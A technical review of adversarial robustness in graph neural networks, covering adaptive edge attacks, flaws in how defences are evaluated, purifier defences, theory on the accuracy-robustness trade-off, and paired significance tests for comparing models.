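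Attackers may also need to know less than this dispute assumes. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adapts to a defence without any access to its internals. It proposes many sets of edge changes, checks how accurate the model is on each, and builds new proposals from the most harmful ones. It needs labels to calculate accuracy, and it needs a very large number of predictions, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues admit can be unrealistic. An attacker who can't query the real system that often could still run the attack on a copy. Mujkanovic and colleagues favoured defences with public code, so copies of the seven they tested should be easy to make.

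The result therefore depends on how much the attacker knows. An operator who keeps the model private and limits queries can reasonably give some weight to results from transfer attacks. But calling a defence robust without stating such conditions is a claim about the worst case, which only a strong adaptive attack or a certificate can test.

### Which nodes the attacker targets

In local attacks, the choice of targets can change the result as much as the choice of attack. Most papers follow the paper that introduced Nettack and select 40 nodes: the ten that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence, the ten it classifies correctly with the least, and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this selection tends to under-represent nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. Undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of such nodes.

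Suppose an attack fools 15% of well-connected targets and 60% of the others. The same attack on the same model would then have an overall success rate of 58% if two of 40 targets were well connected, but 49% if 12 of 50 were. A defence that halved both rates would appear to gain 29 points on the first set of targets and 25 on the second.

This error makes undefended models look more fragile than they are. Like a weak attack, it can inflate the apparent benefit of a defence.

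However, choosing more well-connected nodes as targets doesn't by itself give the right average. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew equal numbers of targets from six groups, and a third of their targets had eight or more neighbours, although most nodes in these graphs have far fewer. To estimate the risk to a typical node, researchers would need to weight each group by its share of the graph's nodes, or report the groups separately.

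### Test nodes that the model has already seen

Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the model's training included the clean test data. This affects evasion tests in the transductive setting, where the model is trained on the original edges before the attack changes them.

The stored-graph defence described earlier is the extreme case, and Gosch and colleagues proved in 2023 that it is perfectly robust at no cost in clean accuracy. If $f$ is any GNN trained on the clean graph $\mathcal G$, and $\tilde f$ is the same model with $\mathcal G$ stored, then for every perturbed graph $\tilde{\mathcal G}$

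$$\tilde f(\tilde{\mathcal G}) = f(\mathcal G)$$

If $\mathcal L_{0/1}$ is the number of errors on the clean graph and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ the number under the worst permitted attack, then

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f) = \mathcal L_{0/1}(\tilde f) = \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)$$

If $f$ makes the fewest possible errors on the clean graph, $\tilde f$ is also an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem. This is because the attacker may always leave the graph unchanged, so no model can make fewer errors in the worst case than it makes on the clean graph, and $f$ already makes the fewest possible there.

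Self-training can unintentionally have a similar effect to storing the clean graph, as it did in the GPRGNN that memorised predicted labels. In the transductive setting, the first model predicts labels for the test nodes from their clean edges, so the final model can learn the correct labels before the attack.

Earlier papers on adversarial training had usually combined it with self-training and credited the result to adversarial training. To separate the two, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both together, then attacked it with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the improvement in attacked accuracy came from self-training. Adversarial training added only a little, and could lower attacked accuracy when used alone. The pattern was the same with other models, graphs and attack strengths.

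The remedy is inductive evaluation, in which a stored training graph contains none of the test nodes' edges. The proofs no longer apply, because the model has to do well on average over nodes it has never seen. A model could still remember edges between training nodes and undo changes to them, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues concentrate their attack on edges that touch the test nodes.

Lee and Park used inductive splits, which prevent this leak, and their results on Cora show what each kind of training contributes. They attacked each model below with PRBCD, computed against that model, with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges. The adversarially trained models also used self-training.

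| Attacked accuracy on Cora (%) | Normal training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.9 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| APPNP | 50.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| GPRGNN | 49.4 | 51.8 | 61.1 |
| GAT | 36.2 | 36.5 | 51.2 |

Self-training still improves the GCN's accuracy by almost six points, so its benefit doesn't come only from leakage. The extra labels probably make the model better in general. Adversarial training has no measurable effect on the GCN or on APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions along the edges by a fixed rule. It adds about nine points for GPRGNN and 15 for GAT, both of which can learn how much to rely on different neighbours. Adversarial training therefore didn't produce the gains attributed to it in the transductive tests of a GCN, but the cleaner test showed that it does help more flexible models.

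Gosch and colleagues' own inductive results are consistent with this. On Cora-ML, under a PRBCD attack with a 25% budget, a normally trained GPRGNN was 46.6% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 69.0% accurate. The training and test attacks were of the same type, which probably favours the adversarially trained model. But both attacks were adaptive, so the gain doesn't come from an attack that transferred poorly.

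Poisoning tests don't have this flaw, since the model trains only on the attacked graph. Comparing evasion and poisoning results can therefore hint at whether a transductive result depends on clean training data. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark is transductive, but GNNGuard did almost as well under poisoning as under evasion, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its low error rates.

The comparison is less favourable to RUNG, the best defence on the benchmark's heterophilous graphs. Hou, Feng and colleagues designed it, in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), after adaptive attacks had exposed what they call a false sense of security. They traced weaknesses in earlier robust GNNs to bias in how those models combine neighbours, which RUNG is meant to avoid. Averaged across the seven attacks, changing one edge on Squirrel flipped 1.7% of RUNG's correct predictions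 under evasion but 13.6% under poisoning. The rates for an undefended GCN were 39% and 42%. RUNG is better in both cases, but its very low evasion rates don't carry over to a model trained on the attacked graph. Part of the increase may come from retraining itself, which can change uncertain predictions even without an attack.

### Stronger attacks since 2025

PRBCD, the attack behind most of these adaptive results, falls well short of the worst case. A search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues that doesn't use gradients lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. Gradients describe the effect of changing one edge at a time and can be wrong about several changes made together. In a test on Cora-ML that targeted nodes individually, with up to ten edge changes each, PRBCD failed to change the prediction for 16 nodes and the new search failed for two.

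The new search's advantage over PRBCD varies with the number of edges the attacker can change. On a network of computer products sold on Amazon, accuracy was 77.3% under PRBCD and 72.9% under the new search when the attacker could change 1% of the edges. At 10%, the figures were 62.0% and 60.1%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

On large graphs, the result can depend heavily on how the attacker organises the search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked a model on OGB-arXiv with a 10% budget. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when they attacked all the test nodes at once, and to 47.6% when they divided the nodes into groups and attacked one group after another. Running only the first search would have overestimated the model's robustness by at least 15.9 points.

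Defended models were also less accurate under the new search than under PRBCD. Many models, including some robust ones, became less accurate than an MLP at a budget of about 5%. Soft-Median-GDC stayed more accurate than an MLP until about 20%, so it still has an advantage, even though earlier attacks had made its accuracy look higher than it was. Adversarial training with the new search made models somewhat more robust, but not significantly.

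In another experiment on Cora-ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their search to reduce the number of nodes for which randomised smoothing could give a guarantee. With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the MLP's accuracy. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so an operator who checked only accuracy on some labelled nodes wouldn't have noticed the attack. The mathematical guarantee is still valid, but a high certified accuracy on the clean graph doesn't mean that the model will certify as many nodes once an attacker has changed the graph.

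*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) introduced the first adaptive edge attacks for five graph transformers, a newer kind of model that can pass information directly between distant nodes. Small changes to the edges sometimes hurt these models more than they hurt ordinary GNNs. After adversarial training with the same attacks, the flexible transformers resisted them significantly better than classic GNNs did.

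### Attacking through the purifier

Several recent defences use a separate component, a purifier, to clean the graph before an ordinary GNN classifies the nodes. To test such a defence adaptively, the attacker has to choose edges that still do harm after the purifier has acted. An attack computed on the classifier alone, without the purifier, is only a transfer attack.

Lee and Park tested their own purifier, GPR-GAE, with an adaptive attack. The purifier assigns each edge a continuous weight instead of keeping or deleting it, so the attack can compute gradients through the purifier. On Cora, a GCN behind the purifier kept an accuracy of 69.7% under PRBCD with a 25% budget and 61.3% with a 50% budget. The best competing model at the 50% budget, an adversarially trained GPRGNN, reached 48.5%. These adaptive results are much better evidence than the transfer results for the same purifier on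 PubMed.

The attacked accuracy may still overstate the purifier's robustness. GPR-GAE cleans the graph in up to five steps, and Lee and Park found that one step shrinks the difference between two randomly perturbed versions of the Cora test graph to at most 40% of its original size. If that held at every step, at most about 1% would remain after five. A good purifier should shrink these differences, but doing so would also weaken the gradients that guide the attack. PRBCD still found harmful edges, lowering accuracy by 18 points at the largest budget. A search that doesn't rely on gradients, like Akhondzadeh and colleagues', would be a useful second test.

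Lee and Park didn't test the older purifiers in the same way. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT delete edges or rebuild the graph in ways that block a direct gradient attack, so each would have needed its own attack. Their comparison of purifiers therefore relied on transferred edges and can't show which purifier would do best against an attacker who knew about it. For SVD-GCN, the 2022 result against such an attacker is very different from the 68.0% it reached on PubMed under transferred edges.

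ProGAP, a purifier that Xue and colleagues proposed in August 2026, learns to recognise hostile edges on one graph. It then adapts to another graph by adding small learned vectors to the features of vulnerable nodes. In their threat model, the attacker knows the edge detector, these vectors and the classifier. Under adaptive evasion attacks, ProGAP's accuracy was 71.5% on Cora and 66.0% on CiteSeer, compared with 59.0% and 45.4% for a GCN. Xue and colleagues conclude that ProGAP withstands an attacker with complete information.

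The results don't fully support that conclusion. ProGAP deletes every edge whose score falls below a threshold, and Xue and colleagues don't explain how their gradient-based attack gets around this step. They describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses", so it is unclear whether they designed one for ProGAP.

The attacks also seem weak. On PubMed, adaptive evasion lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.4%, whereas transferred Metattack edges lowered it to 70.5%. On Cora-ML, SVD-GCN kept an accuracy of 65.8% under adaptive evasion, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had reduced it to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. The adaptive comparison omits GPR-GAE and GADC, two of ProGAP's strongest rivals under transferred attacks.

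*GPromptShield* (November 2026) suggests a way to avoid depending on one property of hostile edges. It attributes the failure of most defences to such hand-picked properties and points to GOOD-AT, which Li and colleagues trained to recognise edges that don't come from the same distribution as the original ones. A learned detector can combine many clues, but it learns them from edges that particular attacks produced, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can search for harmful edges that it accepts. An adaptive test is needed to find out whether enough such edges exist. Lee and Park's comparison used transferred edges, so it doesn't answer this question for GOOD-AT.

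## Must a graph defence give up clean accuracy to gain robustness?

A defence may lower clean accuracy because the loss is unavoidable or because the defence is badly designed. The word "trade-off" is used for three different claims. The strongest is that, on some graphs, no classifier could have both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robustness. A weaker claim is that current defences lose clean accuracy, though better ones might not. The narrowest is that a single method with an adjustable strength loses clean accuracy as that strength is increased. This can happen even when a different method would do better on both measures.

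### The theory from image classification

Much of the theory comes from work on images, where the attacker may shift every pixel by up to a small amount $\epsilon$. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the robust error as the share of inputs for which some permitted change leads to a wrong prediction. They split it into two parts:

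$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. If a model's clean accuracy is 84% and an attacker can flip 30% of its correct predictions, the natural error is 16% and the boundary error is 25.2%, which add up to a robust error of 41.2%.

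This equation holds for every classifier, so it can't establish a conflict by itself. A model that becomes more accurate while its boundary error stays the same also becomes more robust. Zhang and colleagues get a conflict by constructing an example in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates every $\epsilon$. They compare a classifier that follows the alternation exactly with one that always gives the same answer.

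| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the alternation | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The accurate classifier fails completely under attack because every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stretch where its answer is different.

Zhang and colleagues then built a training method, TRADES, with a setting $\lambda$ that controls the balance. It minimises the average of

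$$\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) \;+\; \max_{X'} \, \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct class, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of the score $f(X)$ is the predicted class. The penalty $\phi$ is large when its argument is negative, so the first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises predictions that change when the attacker replaces $X$ with a nearby $X'$. In the alternating example, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate classifier and a very small one to the constant classifier. Changing $\lambda$ trades accuracy against robustness within this one method, and with the data in this example any method has to choose between them.

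An earlier example, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), uses features that are predictive but easy to attack. Suppose one feature is always $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class 95% of the time. Another 100 features are very noisy, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $+0.3$ in one class and $-0.3$ in the other. The mean of the noisy features identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can move that mean from $+0.3$ to $-0.3$, which makes a rule based on it wrong 99.9% of the time. The single feature keeps its sign, so a rule that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier has to use the noisy features, which the attacker can make misleading. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in such a case a classifier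 with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that classifiers of real images don't have to give up accuracy to gain robustness. In the standard image collections they measured, pictures from different classes were more than twice as far apart as the attacker could move them, so no altered picture could be within the attacker's reach of two classes. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on those pictures by giving every altered version the class of its original. This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find one that also works on new pictures.

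### What carries over to graphs

Zhang and colleagues' equation applies directly to attacks on single nodes. Each node is either misclassified on the clean graph, classified correctly but vulnerable to the attack, or safe. A global attack uses one perturbed graph for all nodes, which may correct some errors while causing others, so the worst-case error is at most the combined share of nodes in the first two groups.

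The example with the fragile features fits graphs well, because an edge attack can change the highly informative edges but not a paper's words, which are less informative. Suppose the attacker could give a node any neighbourhood. The model's prediction for that node would be safe only if it were the same for every neighbourhood, so it could depend only on the node's features. A model that was robust at every node could therefore be no more accurate than the best classifier that ignores edges. In Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora, an MLP was 26 points less accurate than a GCN, so the unavoidable loss could be large.

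That argument assumes an unlimited budget. An attacker who can change two edges can cut off a paper with only two edges, but can hardly affect a paper with 50. Whether a graph has an unavoidable trade-off, and how large it is, depends on the budget relative to the number of neighbours and on how much information the edges add to the features.

The reply about well-separated images is less useful here. An edge attack doesn't change features, so two papers with different words remain distinguishable however many citations the attacker adds. A table that lists the subject for each known combination of words would be accurate on known papers and perfectly robust to edge attacks, but no help with a new paper. The GPRGNN that memorised predicted labels was close to such a table. For new nodes, the trade-off depends on whether an attacked node looks like an ordinary node of another class when the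 model considers its features and edges together.

It is also less clear which changes a robust model should resist on graphs than on images, because people can look at an altered image and confirm that its correct class is still the same, but they can't do that for a node with three new neighbours.

### Lee and Park's theorem

Lee and Park base their claim of an inherent trade-off in adversarial training on a theorem, which is the decomposition described earlier. It has an accuracy term for nodes the attack doesn't reach and a robustness term for nodes it does.

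The proof doesn't establish a conflict between the two terms. It only splits the average and uses the fact that predictions for unreached nodes are the same as on the clean graph, without comparing the parameters that would be best for each group. Splitting the same average between papers from before and after 2000 wouldn't show that the two periods conflict. The proof also treats the groups as fixed, although the attacker decides which nodes are affected by choosing the edges.

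Robustness and clean accuracy conflict only if some attacked nodes look like clean nodes of another class. This can happen in the majority-vote example. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, features carry no information, and each neighbour shares a node's class with probability 0.8. A node of class A has three neighbours in A and two in B, and the attacker adds two more in B. The node now has three neighbours in A and four in B. Some clean nodes have the same neighbourhood, and 80% of them belong to B.

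The model has to give all of these nodes the same answer. If a share $t$ of them are attacked nodes of class A, the two possible answers are right with these probabilities:

$$\text{answer A: } t + 0.2\,(1-t) \qquad\qquad \text{answer B: } 0.8\,(1-t)$$

Answer A is better when $t$ exceeds 37.5%. A model that has trained on enough attacks should therefore choose A, and it will then misclassify 80% of the clean nodes with that neighbourhood. Changing the architecture or the training method would not help, because nothing in the input separates the two kinds of node. Only more information, such as useful features, could separate them.

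The purifier that Lee and Park propose as a solution doesn't remove this kind of overlap. A purifier that receives three neighbours in A and four in B also has to guess whether someone has tampered with the graph. However, the overlap seems to matter little on Cora, where adding the purifier made eight classifiers far more robust and changed their clean accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.2 points.

### More accurate models are often more robust

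Mujkanovic and colleagues found in 2022 that defences with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, but they cautioned that stronger defences might behave differently. Their result is evidence against a general trade-off across the methods of that time. It has little bearing on whether a trade-off is unavoidable, because those methods may all have been far from the best possible.

The association between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is partly arithmetic. If an attack flips about the same share of correct predictions in every model, the most accurate model on the clean graph is also the most accurate under attack. Lee and Park's results on Cora, for a PRBCD attack computed against each model with a budget of 25%, follow the same pattern with two exceptions.

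| Model on Cora | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Correct predictions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 76.4 | 36.2 | 53 |
| GCN | 79.4 | 46.9 | 41 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 49.4 | 39 |
| APPNP | 82.1 | 50.9 | 38 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 60.0 | 22 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 61.1 | 23 |

The four undefended models rank in the same order on clean accuracy and on accuracy under attack. The two defended models are about ten points more accurate under attack than any of them, yet both have lower clean accuracy than the undefended GPRGNN. Most of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested were no more robust than a tuned GCN, so their comparison was largely between models like the four undefended ones. A trade-off is more likely to appear among models that are robust. They also left out adversarial training, the method for which researchers most often report a trade-off.

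### Should a model keep its prediction when the evidence changes?

All of these measurements assume that a node's correct class stays the same whatever the attacker does to the edges. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They introduce a reference classifier $g$ and treat its output as the correct class. A change to the graph preserves a node's class if $g$ assigns it the same class before and after the change.

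They use this to separate two kinds of failure. In both, the model $f$ agrees with $g$ about a node on the clean graph. A perturbed graph is an adversarial example if $f$'s prediction for the node changes but $g$'s doesn't. It is an over-robust example if $g$'s prediction changes but $f$'s stays the same, even though the evidence for it has gone.

These definitions reverse the conclusion from Zhang and colleagues' alternating example. An attacker who moves an input by $\epsilon$ puts it in a stretch where the other class is correct. The classifier that follows the alternation changes its prediction correctly, so it has no adversarial examples. The constant classifier is over-robust at every input it classifies correctly. The original conflict arose because robust error compares the prediction for the moved input with the class the input had before the move.

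To measure over-robustness, researchers need to know how likely each class is for every possible graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore used artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, which is a recipe for generating random graphs with classes and features:

1. Give each node one of two classes by tossing a fair coin.
2. Draw the node's features from a bell curve whose centre depends on its class. The distance between the two centres is $K$ standard deviations.
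3. Join each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they have the same class and $q$ if they don't.

Gosch and colleagues used 1,000 nodes and set $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$, which gives the average node about as many neighbours of each kind as on Cora. They used the Bayes classifier as $g$. This is the best possible classifier, which picks the more likely class given everything visible, including the labels of the existing nodes.

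Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by $p/q = 4.2$. Suppose a node has three neighbours in the correct class, one in the other, and typical features for $K = 1.5$, which favour the correct class by about 3.1 to 1. The odds for the correct class are then about $4.2^2 \times 3.1$, or 54 to 1. Two hostile edges reduce them to about 3 to 1, and a third makes the other class more likely, so $g$'s prediction changes.

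The next table shows the Bayes classifier's accuracy with and without the edges. The last two columns give the share of nodes whose predicted class changes after an attacker adds two edges, or two more than the node already has.

| $K$ | Features only (%) | Features and edges (%) | Changed by two edges (%) | Changed by neighbours + 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 31.2 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 93.1 | 19.8 | 92.9 |
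| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.7 | 9.1 |

The accuracy columns also show the size of the unavoidable trade-off under the usual definition, in which the old label always counts as correct. At $K = 1.5$, a model robust to every possible change of edges could reach at most 76.5% clean accuracy, which is 16.6 points below the best possible. At $K = 5$, it would lose only half a point.

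### A proof that no trade-off is necessary

Gosch and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if robustness means having neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. They consider a single node that joins an existing, fully labelled graph, and they minimise

$$\mathcal L(f) \;+\; a\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f,g) \;+\; b\,\mathcal L_{\text{over}}(f,g)$$

$\mathcal L(f)$ is the probability that $f$ misclassifies the new node when there is no attack. The other two terms are the probability that an attacker can find an adversarial example for the node and the probability that an attacker can find an over-robust example for it. According to the theorem, for any non-negative weights $a$ and $b$, every classifier that minimises this sum is a Bayes classifier, so it also has the highest possible clean accuracy.

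The proof adapts an argument that Suggala and colleagues made for images in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2019). The Bayes classifier has the smallest possible $\mathcal L(f)$ by definition. It also gives the same answers as $g$, which is itself a Bayes classifier, so its answer changes exactly when $g$'s does. It therefore has no adversarial examples (where only its own answer changes) and no over-robust examples (where only $g$'s changes), and both robustness terms are zero, their minimum. Any classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a noticeable share of graphs has a larger $\mathcal L(f)$ and can't offset the increase with lower robustness terms.

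The converse is false. A classifier that always gives the opposite answer to $g$ never agrees with $g$ on a clean graph, so by definition it has no adversarial or over-robust examples. At $K = 1.5$ its clean accuracy would be 6.9%.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The set of permitted models must include a Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can represent one.
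- Exact ties between the classes must have probability zero, which is true of their random graphs.
- The attack must come after training, and the proof covers one new node, whereas a global attack targets a whole test set at once.
- The errors are averages over the true distribution. Nothing guarantees that a model will find the optimum from a limited number of labels.

The choice of $g$ is the assumption that matters most in practice. In the block model, a node gets its class before it gets any edges, so tampering with the edges changes only which class looks more likely, not the class itself. Similarly, false citations don't change a paper's subject, and a fraudster who links to many honest accounts is still a fraudster. The operator of a fraud detector wants it to keep flagging that account, even where the added links change the output of $g$. For such uses, the theorem excludes exactly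 the changes on which accuracy and robustness conflict, such as the two edges in the example with classes A and B. The theorem is more relevant where the links help to define the class, as when the label records an account's community.

So the theorem and the earlier example are compatible. A defence need not lose clean accuracy to resist attacks that leave the evidence pointing to the same class, but the trade-off can be unavoidable when an attack makes the evidence point to a different class and the original label is still correct.

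The experiments also suggest that ordinary GNNs are well short of any unavoidable limit. Gosch and colleagues attacked each node with as many edge changes as it had neighbours, and measured how much of the robustness extended past the point where $g$'s output changed. At $K = 0.5$, this was 30.3% of a GCN's robustness under a weak attack that adds edges to similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN with label propagation reduced the 30.3% to 20.9%. Clean accuracy didn't fall, and resistance to true adversarial examples often rose. The GCN alone had not used the labels of neighbouring nodes, which are informative, so there was room to improve both accuracy and robustness.

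Gosch and colleagues found that on Cora-ML, the median paper with one neighbour kept its predicted subject through more than ten edge changes. They take this as a sign of over-robustness but can't confirm it, because real graphs have no Bayes classifier to compare with.

### Clean accuracy after adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct practical test of this trade-off, and the two main papers draw opposite conclusions from it. Gosch and colleagues (2023) write that greater robustness doesn't imply lower clean accuracy, while Lee and Park write that it often comes with a significant loss of accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline.

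On CiteSeer, Gosch and colleagues trained a GPRGNN against attacks with per-node limits. It reached a clean accuracy of 73.7%, and 70.1% under the same kind of attack with a budget of 25%. An undefended GCN reached 72.0% and 45.3%, so the defence appears to be better on both measures. But the defended model differs from the GCN in its architecture and its use of self-training, as well as in adversarial training. The undefended models in the paper's main comparison had no self-training. The appendix contains the intermediate steps between the two models.

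| Model on CiteSeer | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN with self-training | 73.7 | 63.7 |
| GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 |

Adversarial training accounts for only 6.4 of the 24.8 points gained under attack, self-training for 12.9 and the change of architecture for 5.5. Adversarial training left clean accuracy unchanged, so the favourable conclusion about clean accuracy still holds here. But the clean figures come from three random splits with standard errors of about three points, so a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

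On the heterophilous Squirrel graph, comparing an adversarially trained GPRGNN with a GCN overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The adversarially trained GPRGNN had a clean accuracy of 37.8%, compared with 42.0% for the GCN. An ordinary GPRGNN had 40.0%, so nearly half of the gap comes from the architecture. Adversarial training lowered the GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised its accuracy under attack from 28.4% to 33.8%. The two GPRGNNs would have the same average accuracy if attacks occurred 29% of the time.

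In Lee and Park's experiments on Cora, the baseline determines whether adversarial training seems to help or harm clean accuracy.

| Clean accuracy on Cora (%) | Normal training | Self-training | Adversarial, per-node limits | Adversarial, no per-node limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GAT | 76.4 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| APPNP | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 81.2 |

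Both adversarial columns include self-training. With the two methods combined, a GCN scores about one point higher than with normal training but about two points lower than with self-training alone. Averaged over the four models, adversarial training without per-node limits is 0.1 points above normal training and 1.4 points below self-training alone. With per-node limits, it is 1.1 points above and 0.4 points below.

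An operator who wants to know whether a defence combined with self-training would reduce accuracy can compare it with the model already in use. The self-trained model is the right baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by adding robustness, because anyone can use self-training without a defence. Lee and Park use this baseline when they report that GPRGNN loses 1.6 points. Measured this way, the typical loss on Cora is small, and some models lose nothing.

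The problem does not arise on OGB-arXiv, where all training nodes have labels, so self-training has nothing to add. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy there by 1.0 to 1.6 points for GPRGNN and by 2.4 points for APPNP. The standard errors were at most 0.4 points, so these losses are much harder to attribute to chance.

The benefit on that graph was uneven. Under attacks with per-node limits and a 10% budget, training against the same kind of attack raised APPNP's accuracy from 48.4% to 54.0%. GPRGNN's accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 53.5%, and without per-node limits it fell from 50.3% to 48.4%. In that last case, GPRGNN was more accurate without the defence, whether or not it was attacked, so losing clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain in robustness.

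### What happens as the training attack gets stronger

Gosch and colleagues' experiments also allow a rough test of the trade-off within one method, because removing the per-node limits gives the training attack more freedom while the model and the overall budget stay the same. The next table shows how adversarial training affects a self-trained GPRGNN. The figures under attack are all for PRBCD, which has no per-node limits, with a budget of 25%.

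| Change from self-training (points) | Clean, limits | Attacked, limits | Clean, no limits | Attacked, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −0.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | +5.5 |
| Cora-ML | −1.3 | +5.9 | −2.1 | +14.1 |
| CiteSeer | 0.0 | +3.3 | −1.1 | +6.7 |
| PubMed | +1.4 | +9.1 | +1.3 | +18.0 |

Training with the stronger attack gave higher accuracy under attack on all four graphs, but lowered clean accuracy by between 0.1 points (PubMed) and 2.6 points (Cora). The test attack was of the same kind as the stronger training attack, which favours the model trained with it. But that model also did better on three of the four graphs when the test attack had per-node limits. These results are what one would expect if a model relies less on edges the more freely the attacker can change them.

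A trade-off within one method doesn't imply that a defence must lower clean accuracy. On PubMed, adversarial training with the stronger attack gave slightly lower clean accuracy than with the weaker one, but both versions were more accurate on the clean graph than the self-trained model without adversarial training.

The pattern isn't general, either. A GCN can't adjust how it combines neighbours, and on Cora and CiteSeer its clean accuracy was slightly higher without the per-node limits than with them. ChebNetII is another model that learns how far to spread information along the edges. On CiteSeer, adversarial training without per-node limits raised its clean accuracy from 72.2% to 75.4% and its accuracy under PRBCD from 48.4% to 57.8%.

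## Are the reported differences larger than chance and tuning?

A test set is only a sample of nodes, so a measured clean accuracy differs from the model's true accuracy by chance. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ nodes, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The public splits of Cora and CiteSeer, which many papers use, have 1,000 test nodes each. With that many nodes, a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) is about ±2.5 points at 80% accuracy and ±2.9 points at 68%. Many reported losses in clean accuracy are smaller than that. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within half a point would take about 24,600 test nodes, which is more than PubMed has in total.

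The formula also assumes that errors on different nodes are independent. Linked nodes may share errors, in which case the real uncertainty is larger.

### Comparing two models on the same nodes

If two models with accuracies near 80% had separate test sets of 1,000 nodes, the interval for the difference between them would be about 3.5 points either side. But researchers usually test both models on the same nodes, and a node that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by ignoring the nodes that both models get right or both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number of nodes that only the undefended model classifies correctly, and $c$ the number that only the defended model does. The clean loss is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

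$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

McNemar's test, the standard paired test for two classifiers, uses the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If neither model were better, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose two defences each lower clean accuracy from 80% to 78% on 1,000 nodes, but change different numbers of predictions.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
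|---|---|---|
| Right only without the defence ($b$) | 25 | 110 |
| Right only with the defence ($c$) | 5 | 90 |
| Clean loss (points) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| McNemar statistic | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| 95% interval for the loss (points) | 0.9 to 3.1 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

Defence A almost certainly lowers accuracy. Defence B may not, because with 200 nodes changing sides, an imbalance of 20 is not unusual.

On CiteSeer's public split, Wang found that a model classified 22 fewer of 1,000 nodes correctly with the pruning filter than without it. By McNemar's test, that loss is significant only if the two versions differ in whether they are correct on at most 114 nodes. Wang doesn't report this number, so readers can't tell whether the loss is significant.

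Papers could make McNemar's test possible by printing $b$ and $c$ for each comparison. A file listing every test node with its true label and each model's prediction, for every split, training run and perturbed graph, would be more useful. The records have to identify the nodes so that predictions can be matched across models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of language models, kept the outcomes for 5,000 test items under each condition but didn't link them across conditions, which ruled out the test.

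### What a plus-or-minus figure covers

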